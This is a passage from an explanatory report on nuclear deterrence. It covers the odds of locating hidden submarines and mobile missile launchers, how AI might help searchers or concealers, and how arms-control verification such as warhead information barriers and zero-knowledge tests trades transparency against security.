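This reaches 95% after roughly six months. The chance of finding all five is about 10% after 60 days and 0.95⁵, or 77%, after six months. Raising it to 99% would take more than a year.

These assumptions favor the searcher, since they leave out false alarms and anything the defender might do. Russia and China can place sensors, mines and aircraft in these waters close to home, so each side is searching for the other. If the defender would find an intruder at three times the rate that the intruder would find its target, the defender has a 75% chance of finding the other first. A missile submarine can also lead a suspected follower past sensors on the seabed, a tactic the CIA called "delousing".

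The calculation doesn't apply if an attack submarine waits outside the port and follows its target from the start. Stefanick considers this the most plausible way to threaten an enemy's missile submarines, but it would occupy a large share of the American attack submarine fleet, which numbered 50 in 2022. American missile submarines are even harder to find because they patrol tens of millions of square kilometers of open ocean. The search phase alone would take roughly ten times as long.

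Most underwater drones have too little energy to follow a submarine for long, so one would have to hand over to another wherever the submarine went. If the drones could signal to each other across 10 kilometers, covering 10 million square kilometers would take about 100,000 of them. Doubling the signaling distance would cut the number to 25,000, but it would require a louder signal, which the submarine could hear more easily.

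Satellites avoid the problem of distance. A submerged submarine's wake can disturb the surface enough for their radar to detect, and their laser pulses can penetrate the upper layers of the sea. Stefanick reports that the wake becomes much harder to detect when the wind is strong or the submarine is slow or deep, and missile submarines normally run both slow and deep. Clouds block the laser, and they cover between half and nearly 80% of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years.

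Others have been less confident. The subtitle of *Transparent Oceans* (2020), from Australia's National Security College, warns that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable". Sources also disagree about China's submarines in particular. CSIS describes China's current missile submarines as "two magnitudes noisier" than American and Russian ones and thinks they probably wouldn't survive. *China's deep difficulty* (2025), from the Australian research institute ASPI, also finds that no country's submarines are close to American ones in quietness. Stefanick cites Chinese sources that put their submarines' noise on a par with an older American class, but he relies more on the protection of coastal waters than on those claims. CSIS expects the submarines to retreat to safe waters in a crisis, but says their missiles couldn't reach most of the United States from there. If so, a longer-range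 missile could reduce China's problem even if its submarines got no quieter.

### Finding launchers on land

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. These trucks have much less space to hide in than submarines, but they can use tunnels, bridges, netting and cloudy nights for cover. North Korea houses its launchers underground, mostly in narrow mountain valleys, according to CSIS.

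In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that this kind of concealment is becoming unreliable. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. Their summary for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, cites better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and signal interception, and faster delivery of the results to commanders.

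An attacker has to strike quickly because a launcher keeps moving after a sensor has seen it. At 60 kilometers an hour, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometers after ten minutes, an area of about 310 square kilometers. After half an hour the area is nine times as large. An attacker that can't pinpoint the launcher has to bombard the whole area, so halving the delay would reduce the number of warheads needed by three-quarters, though a launcher driving twice as fast would cancel that gain.

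Machine analysis could shorten the delay. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, said that the United States probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Software could learn to recognize Chinese launchers from photographs of military parades. But the defender can build decoys, cover long stretches of road with netting or, in a war, attack the satellites. Most of these measures require less advanced technology than the searcher needs.

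Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 is the best recent evidence from an actual war. Israel had spent years infiltrating Iran's military and smuggling in drones. It says it destroyed 120 missile launchers, a third of Iran's prewar force, and CSIS reports that Iranian attacks fell from 150 missiles in the first two waves to a few tens in each later one. This was a great success against conventional missiles, but a strike that left two-thirds of the launchers intact would have been a disaster for the attacker if the missiles had been nuclear.

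The same month, Ukraine used small drones hidden in cargo trucks to attack about 40 Russian aircraft, including strategic bombers. Some experts estimate that the attack damaged or destroyed up to 70% of Russia's operational bombers. The aircraft were parked in the open on airfields, so the attack is evidence about protecting bases, not about finding hidden weapons.

CSIS also modeled an American nuclear strike on China in 2035. Only two or three missiles in silos would survive. If China had already moved its mobile missiles out of their garrisons, at most 22 launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. Far fewer would survive a surprise attack in peacetime. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether China has enough warning to disperse its launchers and does so, which a count of missiles would not show. CSIS calls even the larger number of survivors a poor return on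 China's build-up, though 30 warheads of 425 kilotons each would devastate American cities.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

To disarm a rival, an attacker has to destroy every weapon, so small chances of failure add up. Suppose it finds and destroys each weapon with probability p, and success against one has no bearing on success against another. It then destroys all n weapons with probability pⁿ:

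| Chance of destroying each weapon | All of 10 destroyed | All of 50 destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

An attacker with a 1% deterrence threshold accepts at most a 1% chance that at least one weapon survives, so it would need to destroy each of 10 weapons with 99.9% probability, or each of 50 with 99.98%. The table also shows one reason Lieber and Press object to deep arms cuts. If each weapon has a 95% chance of being destroyed, cutting an arsenal from 50 to 10 raises the chance of a perfect first strike from 8% to 60%.

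Weapons have become much better at hitting targets the attacker has found. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo, and by 2017 it had about a 90% chance, according to the Belfer Center summary. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains that greater accuracy also lets an attacker aim several warheads at one silo. Previously, a warhead that missed could explode and destroy or deflect the next one. If each warhead has a 90% chance of success and failures are independent, the chance of destroying all of 200 silos is practically zero with one warhead per silo, 13% with two, 82% with three and 98% with four.

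Extra warheads don't help much when the attacker doesn't know where the target is. If the attacker has only a 95% chance of knowing where a submarine is, firing more warheads at the suspected position can't raise the chance of destroying it above 95%. This is why whether surveillance can defeat concealment now matters more than whether warheads can destroy hardened targets.

The attacker might tolerate a few survivors if it had good missile defenses. If it has a 95% chance of destroying each of 50 single-warhead missiles, there is an 8% chance that none survive and a 54% chance that no more than two do. Defenses that could reliably stop two missiles would therefore raise its chance of escaping retaliation from 8% to 54%. A surviving submarine would be harder to defend against, because one may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

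The assumption of independence is often wrong, and this can help either side, because a shared cause makes it more likely that all the weapons are stopped and also more likely that none are. If a single cause, such as a break-in to the enemy's command network, decides the fate of all 50 weapons, and each still has a 95% chance of being out of action, the chance of stopping all of them is 95% instead of 8%. But there is also a 5% chance that all 50 remain usable. On average, 2.5 weapons escape in both cases.

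In a more realistic example between these extremes, an attacker has a 20% chance of disabling the command system entirely, and otherwise has to destroy 50 weapons, with a 95% chance of destroying each. The chance that none can retaliate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.077, or about 26%. This is more than three times the original 7.7%, but still far from enough.

States prepare for the loss of their command systems. The American one has more than 150 component systems, and some states have bunkers 700 meters underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack could at least delay a response and give the attacker time to hunt for launchers and submarines. But an attacker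 couldn't safely test its software on the real network, because the test might be mistaken for the start of a war.

An attack can also fail because its errors share a cause. If one program produces all 50 target reports, a decoy that fools it once may fool it every time. Adding sensors then gives less protection than their number suggests.

### Whether AI favors the searcher

Lieber and Press expected better sensors and computers to keep eroding concealment. Ludvik largely accepts the trend but finds some of their evidence weaker than it looks. Because of secrecy, Lieber and Press had to rely on old data about the vulnerability of Soviet submarines, which doesn't show how vulnerable submarines are now. They also analyzed sensor coverage of North Korea's road network, but acknowledged that the result didn't apply to countries as big as Russia and China.

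The political scientist Edward Geist makes the opposite case in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), Herbert Lin's review of the book, sets out its two main arguments. Data may be false, and a commander needs a theory about which data to ignore. That theory can't come from the data alone, since the information used to check them may be false too.

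Geist's other argument comes from the theory of computation. Many different situations could explain the same set of sensor reports, and the work of choosing among them can grow faster than the available computing power. If a satellite photographs ten moving objects that it can't tell apart, there are 3.6 million ways to match the objects in one image to those in the next, and about 13 trillion ways to match them across three images. A program doesn't have to try every match, and Lin points out that the theory rules out fast solutions only for the worst cases. Approximate answers are often much easier to compute. But a defender has good reason to create hard cases, and an approximate answer may not be good enough for a strike that has to destroy every target.

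The argument about false data seems the stronger of the two, because faster computers don't solve that problem. AI could also help the defender. Geist imagines "fog-of-war machines" that would make deception systematic. Karadeniz (2025), reviewing Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, writes that these machines would combine AI-generated deepfakes with false signals and radar deception. A simpler method is to play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy suggests that a state could also alter its missile tests so that a rival's defense system trains on misleading data, and the same could presumably work with launchers at a parade.

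Lin adds that the defender knows its own weapons best and can use simulated attacks to learn which countermeasures work. Stefanick expects machine learning to help sensors in home waters more than distant ones, because those in home waters can continuously collect data about the local background noise. Both arguments assume the defender has time to respond.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) questions that assumption, arguing that disarming strikes have been impractical because of cost rather than physics. It forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment tenfold. A state with a large lead in AI could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. The defense loses the race if it needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1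 million missile, but wins it if the interceptor costs $100,000.

The accounts of two space companies that Pimpale cites make a tenfold saving look difficult. Research takes 28% to 48% of their spending, administration and sales about 21%, and the direct cost of what they sell 31% to 51%. Even if AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their current level. To reach a tenth, direct costs would have to fall by about 70% to 80% as well. Pimpale's partial answer is that component prices themselves consist largely of research and testing. A device that satellites use for orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

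Cheaper satellites would allow more observations, but they wouldn't make the wake of a deep, slow submarine stronger. More observations help if errors are random, but they help much less if decoys cause the errors. Pimpale's scenario is more threatening to launchers on land, where the signal is strong and the main difficulties are coverage and delay. It is most threatening if the lead is so large that the defender can't afford to build new decoys and submarines in time.

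As of 2026, the evidence favors concealment for the largest powers. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) reports that experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate, despite problems with some of its forces and growing American missile defenses. Lieber and Press themselves expected the most powerful states to be able to keep their forces safe, and weaker ones to struggle. North Korea is in a much worse position than Russia because it has little territory in which to hide its forces. But poor odds of concealment don't make an attack inevitable. Small arsenals have always been somewhat vulnerable, yet Ludvik notes that no crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power capable of disarming it has ended in a disarming strike. He credits conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography.

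The contest between surveillance and concealment may be different for weapons that a state hasn't finished building. A state can't move a factory every night, but inspectors and spies may not know which country to search. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models the search for secret nuclear programs and assumes that a program has a 50% chance of being detected when the technologies for finding and hiding are evenly matched.

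### Not knowing who is winning

If surveillance did win, the losing side might not find out. A submarine hears nothing unusual when a quieter one follows it. In the 1970s, the CIA concluded that the Soviet Navy knew about American proposals to trail its missile submarines, but that did not mean it knew whether the Americans had succeeded.

The watched side can check only for surveillance methods it has thought of. Suppose a navy believes there is a 50% chance that a rival vessel is following one of its submarines, and each sweep would discover a follower 30% of the time. After ten sweeps find nothing, the chance falls below 3%. Now suppose that half of that 50% was instead the chance that the rival was tracking the submarine with a new satellite sensor, which the sweeps can't detect. Ten clean sweeps then reduce the total chance that the rival is tracking the submarine only from 50% to 34%,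 and another hundred would hardly change it.

False confidence and false alarm create different risks. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI systems able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. But its confidence falls only if it learns about these systems, and until then it has no reason to add decoys or change its patrols. A state that wrongly believes its rival has located all its retaliatory forces may build more weapons or prepare to launch them at the first warning. Horowitz (2026) judges that nuclear states with less confidence in their second-strike forces are more likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation.

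Attempts to hide weapons can make a crisis more dangerous. Russia could launch its nuclear-powered Burevestnik missile early in a crisis to keep it from being destroyed on the ground, much as it would send out submarines and mobile launchers. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* notes that a rival might interpret the launch as preparation for an attack.

The searching side can't be sure of its position either, because successful deception looks the same to it as successful surveillance. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has fooled its tracking system, and that the system would report finding every weapon 90% of the time whether or not it had been fooled. After the report arrives, the chance of deception is still 10%. The report would be informative only if a fooled system produced it more or less often than a working one,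 and a competent deceiver tries to prevent that difference.

A navy can partly test a tracking system by checking whether a submarine surfaces where the system predicted, but it can't rehearse destroying every submarine and launcher at once, and a rival might let it track some real weapons in order to protect others. Lalwani asked whether a president would accept without question that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. A president with a 1% deterrence threshold shouldn't attack if there is a 10% chance that the system has been fooled and weapons would survive. But the Chinese government can't see how much doubt the president has, so it can't know whether its decoys are protecting it.

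## Why checking weapons can endanger the state being checked

Rivals could settle many of these doubts by allowing inspections. An inspector in a missile garrison can check whether the trucks are decoys instead of guessing from satellite images. But the inspector also learns how thick the doors are, where the guards stand and which roads the trucks use, all of which would help in an attack. Arms control agreements therefore face a *transparency-security trade-off*, in which the information that proves compliance may also help the other side attack.

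Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use this trade-off to explain why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can normally prove it isn't arming by giving its rival enough access. If access were harmless, states that feared cheating would accept inspections and have little reason to give up on an agreement.

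### When no amount of inspection is acceptable

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B may try to arm in secret, and state A wants to prevent this. In each period, A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or takes costly action, such as an invasion or its own arms build-up. B decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest in a weapon. An investment may fail, and A may detect it before it succeeds. Monitoring makes detection more likely, though not certain, and never produces false alarms.

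To illustrate the conditions, suppose the disputed goods are worth 100 in total, counting all future periods, and both sides value the next period at 90% of the present one. Conflict would leave A with 65 and B with 30, destroying the other 5. If B already had the weapon, conflict would leave it with 70. Each attempt to build the weapon costs 1 and succeeds 10% of the time. With these numbers, B arms if there is no agreement, and A prefers conflict to letting B continue.

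An agreement saves the 5 that conflict would destroy, and A can offer B up to that amount as a reward for restraint. B loses the reward if A detects an attempt to arm or if the weapon appears. By cheating, B gains on average

0.9 × 0.1 × (70 − 30) − 1 = 2.6.

If d is the chance that A detects a failed attempt, B's expected loss is

0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9d) × 5.

The loss is at least as large as the gain if d is 53% or more, a condition called the *transparency requirement*. If A's spies and satellites can already detect 53% of attempts, the two states can make an agreement without any inspections. If they detect only 30%, B has to allow inspections that raise d to at least 53%.

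The *security requirement* limits how much B can let inspectors learn. B could always expel them and start arming openly, which would be worth 32.9 to it in this example, so an agreement has to give B at least 32.9 and can give A no more than 67.1. If the inspectors' knowledge would raise A's result in a conflict from 65 to more than 67.1, A would do better to break the agreement and use what it had learned. B can foresee this, so it will keep the inspectors out.

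Whether any agreement is possible then depends on how much useful military information comes with each improvement in detection:

| Value shifted from B to A in a conflict, per 10 percentage points of extra detection | Detection A needs | Detection B can safely allow | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 56% | 72% | Yes |
| 1 | 60% | 51% | No |

A needs a higher level in the lower rows of the table because a weakened B has more to gain from the weapon. In the last row, any inspection good enough to satisfy A reveals too much to be safe for B.

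The first row illustrates Coe and Vaynman's most surprising result. If monitoring reveals nothing of military use, an agreement is always possible, no matter how tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would notice cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. As long as B complied, both sides would save the cost of arming.

The model also suggests that refusing inspectors is poor evidence of cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out in an appendix that, without an agreement, B stays closed even though A already knows that B is arming. B's secrecy protects its prospects in a conflict, not the secret of the program. In a version of the model where both sides can arm and inspect each other, no agreement is possible if the trade-off is too severe for either side.

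The danger to the inspected state depends on what inspectors have to see and what else is nearby. A ban on producing the uranium or plutonium for bombs requires access to a few large plants. A ban on turning this material into weapons might require access to many military bases, because the work is small in scale and resembles ordinary explosives testing. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives.

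### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three very different sets of negotiations. In Iraq after the Gulf War, outside intelligence was clearly inadequate, since the United States had missed much of Iraq's nuclear program before 1991. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have had to cover Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programs and protected him. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these, and it kept obstructing visits after it had no weapons left to hide, which supports the theory.

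Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is much less certain, because President Bush privately believed that American forces would enter Iraq even if Saddam left.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one without inspections. Conscripts and aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work quickly, so limits on them would have required inspectors. The Allies knew inspections could work, because they had carried them out in defeated Germany. But Britain wouldn't accept them at home. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty feared inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then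 have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against a German attack. Britain was in effect relying on uncertainty about the quality of its forces, and inspections would have removed that uncertainty.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers and using inspections to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, which relied on satellites for verification. They could count launchers by satellite but not the missiles themselves, so the agreement limited silos and submarines. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites.

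*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) offers another explanation. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space program and its military missiles. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known pads. This made it easier for American analysts to tell them apart, and Vaynman and Volpe think better satellites had little to do with it. A freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. So the comparison fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the trade-off was the cause.

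The evidence is better for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. These missiles traveled on trucks, so satellites alone could not verify that they were gone. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Critics inside the government called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a cereal factory. The United States later realized what Soviet inspectors could do with the same access to American sites.

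The solution was to collect less information. One Soviet plant made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. Their first stages were identical, but their second stages had different dimensions. American technicians developed a scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage inside a closed canister without showing the rest of the missile. The Soviets later complained that its images were several centimeters larger than the agreement allowed, which suggests they were watching carefully for extra information.

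Soviet leaders had also come to see inspections as less dangerous, because they had decided that the generals who opposed them were mostly protecting the army's reputation. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, warned that foreigners would "see all that shame". The politicians outvoted him. This change in attitude and the scanner's more limited output had both eased the trade-off.

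Arms control is rare, but less so than the title of Coe and Vaynman's article might suggest. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This share indicates how much was at stake in the cases they chose, but it doesn't estimate how much arming the trade-off caused.

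### How new monitoring technology affects agreements

Better monitoring can improve spying as much as it improves verification, so it doesn't always make agreements easier to reach. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) identifies three factors that determine which effect is stronger.

One is how well a state can monitor its rival without consent. If satellites improve, an agreement that relies on them creates no new danger, because the rival would be under observation anyway. In the earlier example, A can detect 30% of attempts alone. If better satellites raised that to 53%, B wouldn't have to admit inspectors.

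*Demonstrable control* matters when monitoring requires consent. It means that the two sides can limit what an instrument collects and show each other that the limit works. Human inspectors do badly by this standard because the host can choose their route and confiscate their notes, but can't stop them from looking around or find out what they remember. With a camera, the two sides can fix the direction and resolution in advance. Old, familiar equipment has an advantage because both sides know what it can do.

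If a state becomes better at hiding violations, its rival will demand more intrusive inspections, but if it becomes better at hiding secrets unrelated to the agreement, it can admit inspectors more safely. Most methods of concealment probably help hide both. In 1979, for example, the United States feared that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of American reconnaissance satellites and would use them to hide weapons. Members of Congress then questioned whether satellites could still verify compliance with the SALT II treaty.

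By these standards, small satellites are the most promising of the four technologies that Vaynman examines. They need no consent, and a government can publish commercial images as proof of a violation without revealing its own intelligence methods. Drones are useful for spying but awkward for treaty inspections, because they can easily leave an agreed route. 3D printing makes weapons parts easier to produce in secret, although its digital records may also help inspectors.

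Vaynman expected artificial intelligence to make agreements less likely. A state under inspection can't be sure what its rival's software will infer from apparently harmless data, and the rival can't reassure it without revealing how the software works. Some of the weaknesses she described in 2021, such as the ability of a few stickers to fool an image classifier, may matter less as AI improves, but the problem of unexpected inferences gets worse because more capable software can learn more from the same inspection.

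### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

Nearly all military technology has civilian uses, so calling a technology "dual-use" explains little about whether states can limit it. Vaynman and Volpe separate two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors checking a widely used technology are likely to learn about many other things too, so integration determines how dangerous the monitoring is to the inspected state.

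| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with little or limited inspection: warships, aircraft |
| Hard to distinguish | Agreements with intrusive inspection: nuclear and chemical technology | Worst prospects: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space weapons since 1970 |

Nuclear technology shows that inspection may still be possible when a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and only close inspection can tell which. But the plant is usually separate from the rest of the armed forces, so a visit reveals little about tanks or aircraft. In the 1960s, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also saw a benefit, because inspections would show the Soviet Union that West Germany wasn't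 building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

Space technology had both problems by the late 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections could create an "unacceptable risk" by disclosing information about other systems. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

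Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 technologies over 29 periods. By their own count, 23 periods strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the theory predicts "modest" prospects when a technology has only one of the two problems, and almost any outcome fits that prediction. Both the nuclear inspections of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the failure to limit rockets in the 1960s count as strong support for it. The predictions for the best and worst cases are more specific, but they cover only seven periods. In the five periods with the worst prospects, the only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong with these hardest cases.

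### Why agreements sometimes follow political upheaval

Governments' willingness to sign agreements often changes while the technology and inspection methods stay the same for years. *Enemies in Agreement* explains some of these changes by political volatility, such as a new leader or public unrest in the rival state. Volatility makes a government less sure of its earlier judgment of whether the rival would cheat. Vaynman argues that this uncertainty encourages agreements, even when nobody knows whether the new leader is better or worse than the last.

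Suppose a state gains 10 from an agreement if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 30 without inspections but only 2 with them. Inspections also reduce the state's payoff by 3 in either case, which includes the harm from the secrets they reveal. If the state thinks there is only a 10% chance that the rival will comply, it expects to lose from any agreement, with or without inspections. If political upheaval raises that chance to 50%, the state would still lose 10 on average without inspections but would gain 1 with them. Vaynman calls this path "risking".

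States that already trust each other take a different path, which she calls "hedging". If the state in the example is 90% confident that the other will comply, it does slightly better without inspections, and an informal understanding may be enough. If upheaval lowers that confidence, it may want a written agreement with some light reporting.

The INF Treaty is Vaynman's main case. In late 1986, Soviet advisers were trying to judge what Ronald Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and Republican losses in Congress meant for American policy. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible. This is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's account, since uncertainty may explain why the two sides tried again, and the factory scanner may explain why they could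 agree on inspections. But we can't tell from one treaty how much each contributed.

### Treaty rules that limit concealment

Some verification rules make surveillance easier without requiring on-site inspections. A missile being tested radios performance data, known as *telemetry*, to engineers on the ground. A rival that intercepts these signals can estimate how much weight the missile carries and how many warheads it releases. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) lists Soviet encryption of test data among the violations of SALT II.

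According to the Federation of American Scientists' outline of its rules, the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) banned each side from denying telemetry data, interfering with the other's satellites, or concealing things in ways that prevented satellites from verifying compliance. The rules also provided for data exchanges, twelve types of inspection and exhibition, and continuous monitoring of plants that assembled mobile missiles. Under the treaty's "cooperative measures", one side could ask the other to display mobile launchers and bombers in the open so that satellites could photograph them.

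Open displays let a rival count mobile launchers without learning where they will go afterward. The owner is exposed only during the display, and can limit the danger by showing only part of its force at a time.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had simpler rules. It provided for two types of inspection and exchanges of some telemetry, but dropped START's ban on encryption. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) criticizes the loss of this ban and several other START measures, although it acknowledges additions such as the tracking of serial numbers. The Arms Control Association (2010), in *New START Verification*, had argued that a rule is justified only if it helps to check an agreed limit, and not just because it provides more intelligence. This seems a reasonable defense of the telemetry rules, because New START set no limit on the weight a missile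 could carry.

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that the United States has regarded a treaty as effectively verifiable if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, even if it could not detect every violation. Coe and Vaynman's transparency requirement is similar in that it doesn't require perfect detection either.

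Rules like these last only as long as the treaty that contains them. Breaking Defense's *US Missile Warning Sats Fair Game If No New START* (2019) noted that every bilateral nuclear arms treaty since the early 1970s had banned interference with verification satellites, and that the ban would end when New START did. New START expired in February 2026.

### How an information barrier works

Past treaties counted missiles and bombers because these are large and their owners could show them without revealing how a bomb works. Verifying that a state has dismantled a warhead is harder. An inspector has to confirm that the object being dismantled is a real warhead, but a detailed measurement of its radiation or shape could reveal the design. Revealing it would weaken the owner's security and might help other countries build weapons.

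An *information barrier* is a device that takes the sensitive measurement, processes it internally and displays only a limited result, such as a green light for "genuine" or a red one for "not genuine". Often the device compares the object with a *template*, or "golden copy", a warhead that both sides already accept as real. Inspectors might choose this warhead at random from missiles on active duty, since a country is unlikely to arm its operational missiles with fakes.

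Using a barrier means that both sides have to trust the device. The owner needs to know that it isn't secretly storing or transmitting the data, and the inspectors need to know that nobody has rigged it to report a pass every time. Modern chips contain millions of components about 50 nanometers across, too small for X-ray imaging to check individually. Some researchers have therefore proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose larger parts are easier to examine. But both sides would still have to trust the software these computers run.

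### Showing that two objects match

A *zero-knowledge proof* establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the inspector never collects the secret. For warheads, the statement is that a candidate matches the template.

For example, the owner of two sealed crates wants to prove that they weigh the same without revealing the weight, which is 60 kilograms. The owner secretly prepares two sealed counterweights of 40 kilograms each. The inspector tosses a coin to decide which counterweight goes with which crate, then weighs each pair. Both pairs weigh 100 kilograms, the total the two sides agreed on in advance, so the inspector learns only that the crates match.

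Now suppose the crates really weigh 60 and 50 kilograms. The owner can prepare counterweights of 40 and 50, but both scales show 100 only if the coin matches each counterweight with the right crate. Otherwise they show 110 and 90. The owner has a 50% chance of passing once and a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten times in a row, with new counterweights each time. An honest owner passes every time and reveals nothing.

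Equal weight wouldn't prove that two warheads are the same, because lead can weigh as much as uranium. A real test has to measure something difficult to imitate. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on how different isotopes, or forms of an element, absorb neutrons at particular energies. Uranium-235, the isotope that makes a uranium bomb possible, absorbs strongly at 8.8 electronvolts. Faster neutrons reach the detector sooner, so a neutron's arrival time gives its energy.

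The test has several steps:

1. The owner places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the neutron beam.
2. A pulse of neutrons passes through the foil and the golden copy to a detector about two meters away.
3. A circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in two agreed periods. One, from 54 to 58 microseconds after the pulse, covers the energy that uranium-235 absorbs. The other, from 95 to 105 microseconds, provides a comparison.
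4. The inspectors divide the first counting rate by the second.
5. They repeat the measurement on the candidate with the same foil, and a statistical test agreed beforehand decides whether the results match.

The foil hides how much uranium-235 the warhead part contains. If the part contained 7 units and the foil 5, the inspectors would see the effect of 12 units. They couldn't tell whether the split was 7 and 5 or 8 and 4. But if somebody replaced the part with one containing 2 units, the total would fall to 7 and the ratio would change.

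Kowitt and colleagues tried the method with simple uranium targets in place of warheads. The highly enriched target gave a ratio of 0.372, and the fake, made of depleted uranium, gave 0.482. The difference was about six times the combined measurement error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Two measurements of the enriched target on different days agreed closely.

Their circuit contains no software or digital chips. It has about 500 ordinary components, all large enough to check one by one, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal from the detector. To protect the owner further, the inspecting side could supply several copies and let the owner take apart all but two. If two of ten copies were rigged, the chance that both would survive is 1 in 45. But a single rigged copy would survive one time in five, so the owner would want many more than ten copies if one leak could reveal the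 design.

The experiment is a convincing test of the circuit, but a treaty would need much more. Kowitt and colleagues didn't test plutonium, realistic warhead shapes or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. The result came from two days when the neutron source was stable, but on another day its output varied by more than 15%. The owner and the inspectors would also have to check the detector, the cables and the power supply. No country has yet verified the dismantling of another's nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement.

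Even a perfect version would show only whether a particular object matches the template. If the golden copy were a fake, identical fakes would pass. And if a state with 110 warheads declared 100, all 100 could pass while ten stayed hidden. To look for the other ten, inspectors would need access to places the state had not declared, which could include almost any military base. They would learn about the bases they searched, even if an information barrier hid the design of the warheads.

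## Whether stability itself can be verified

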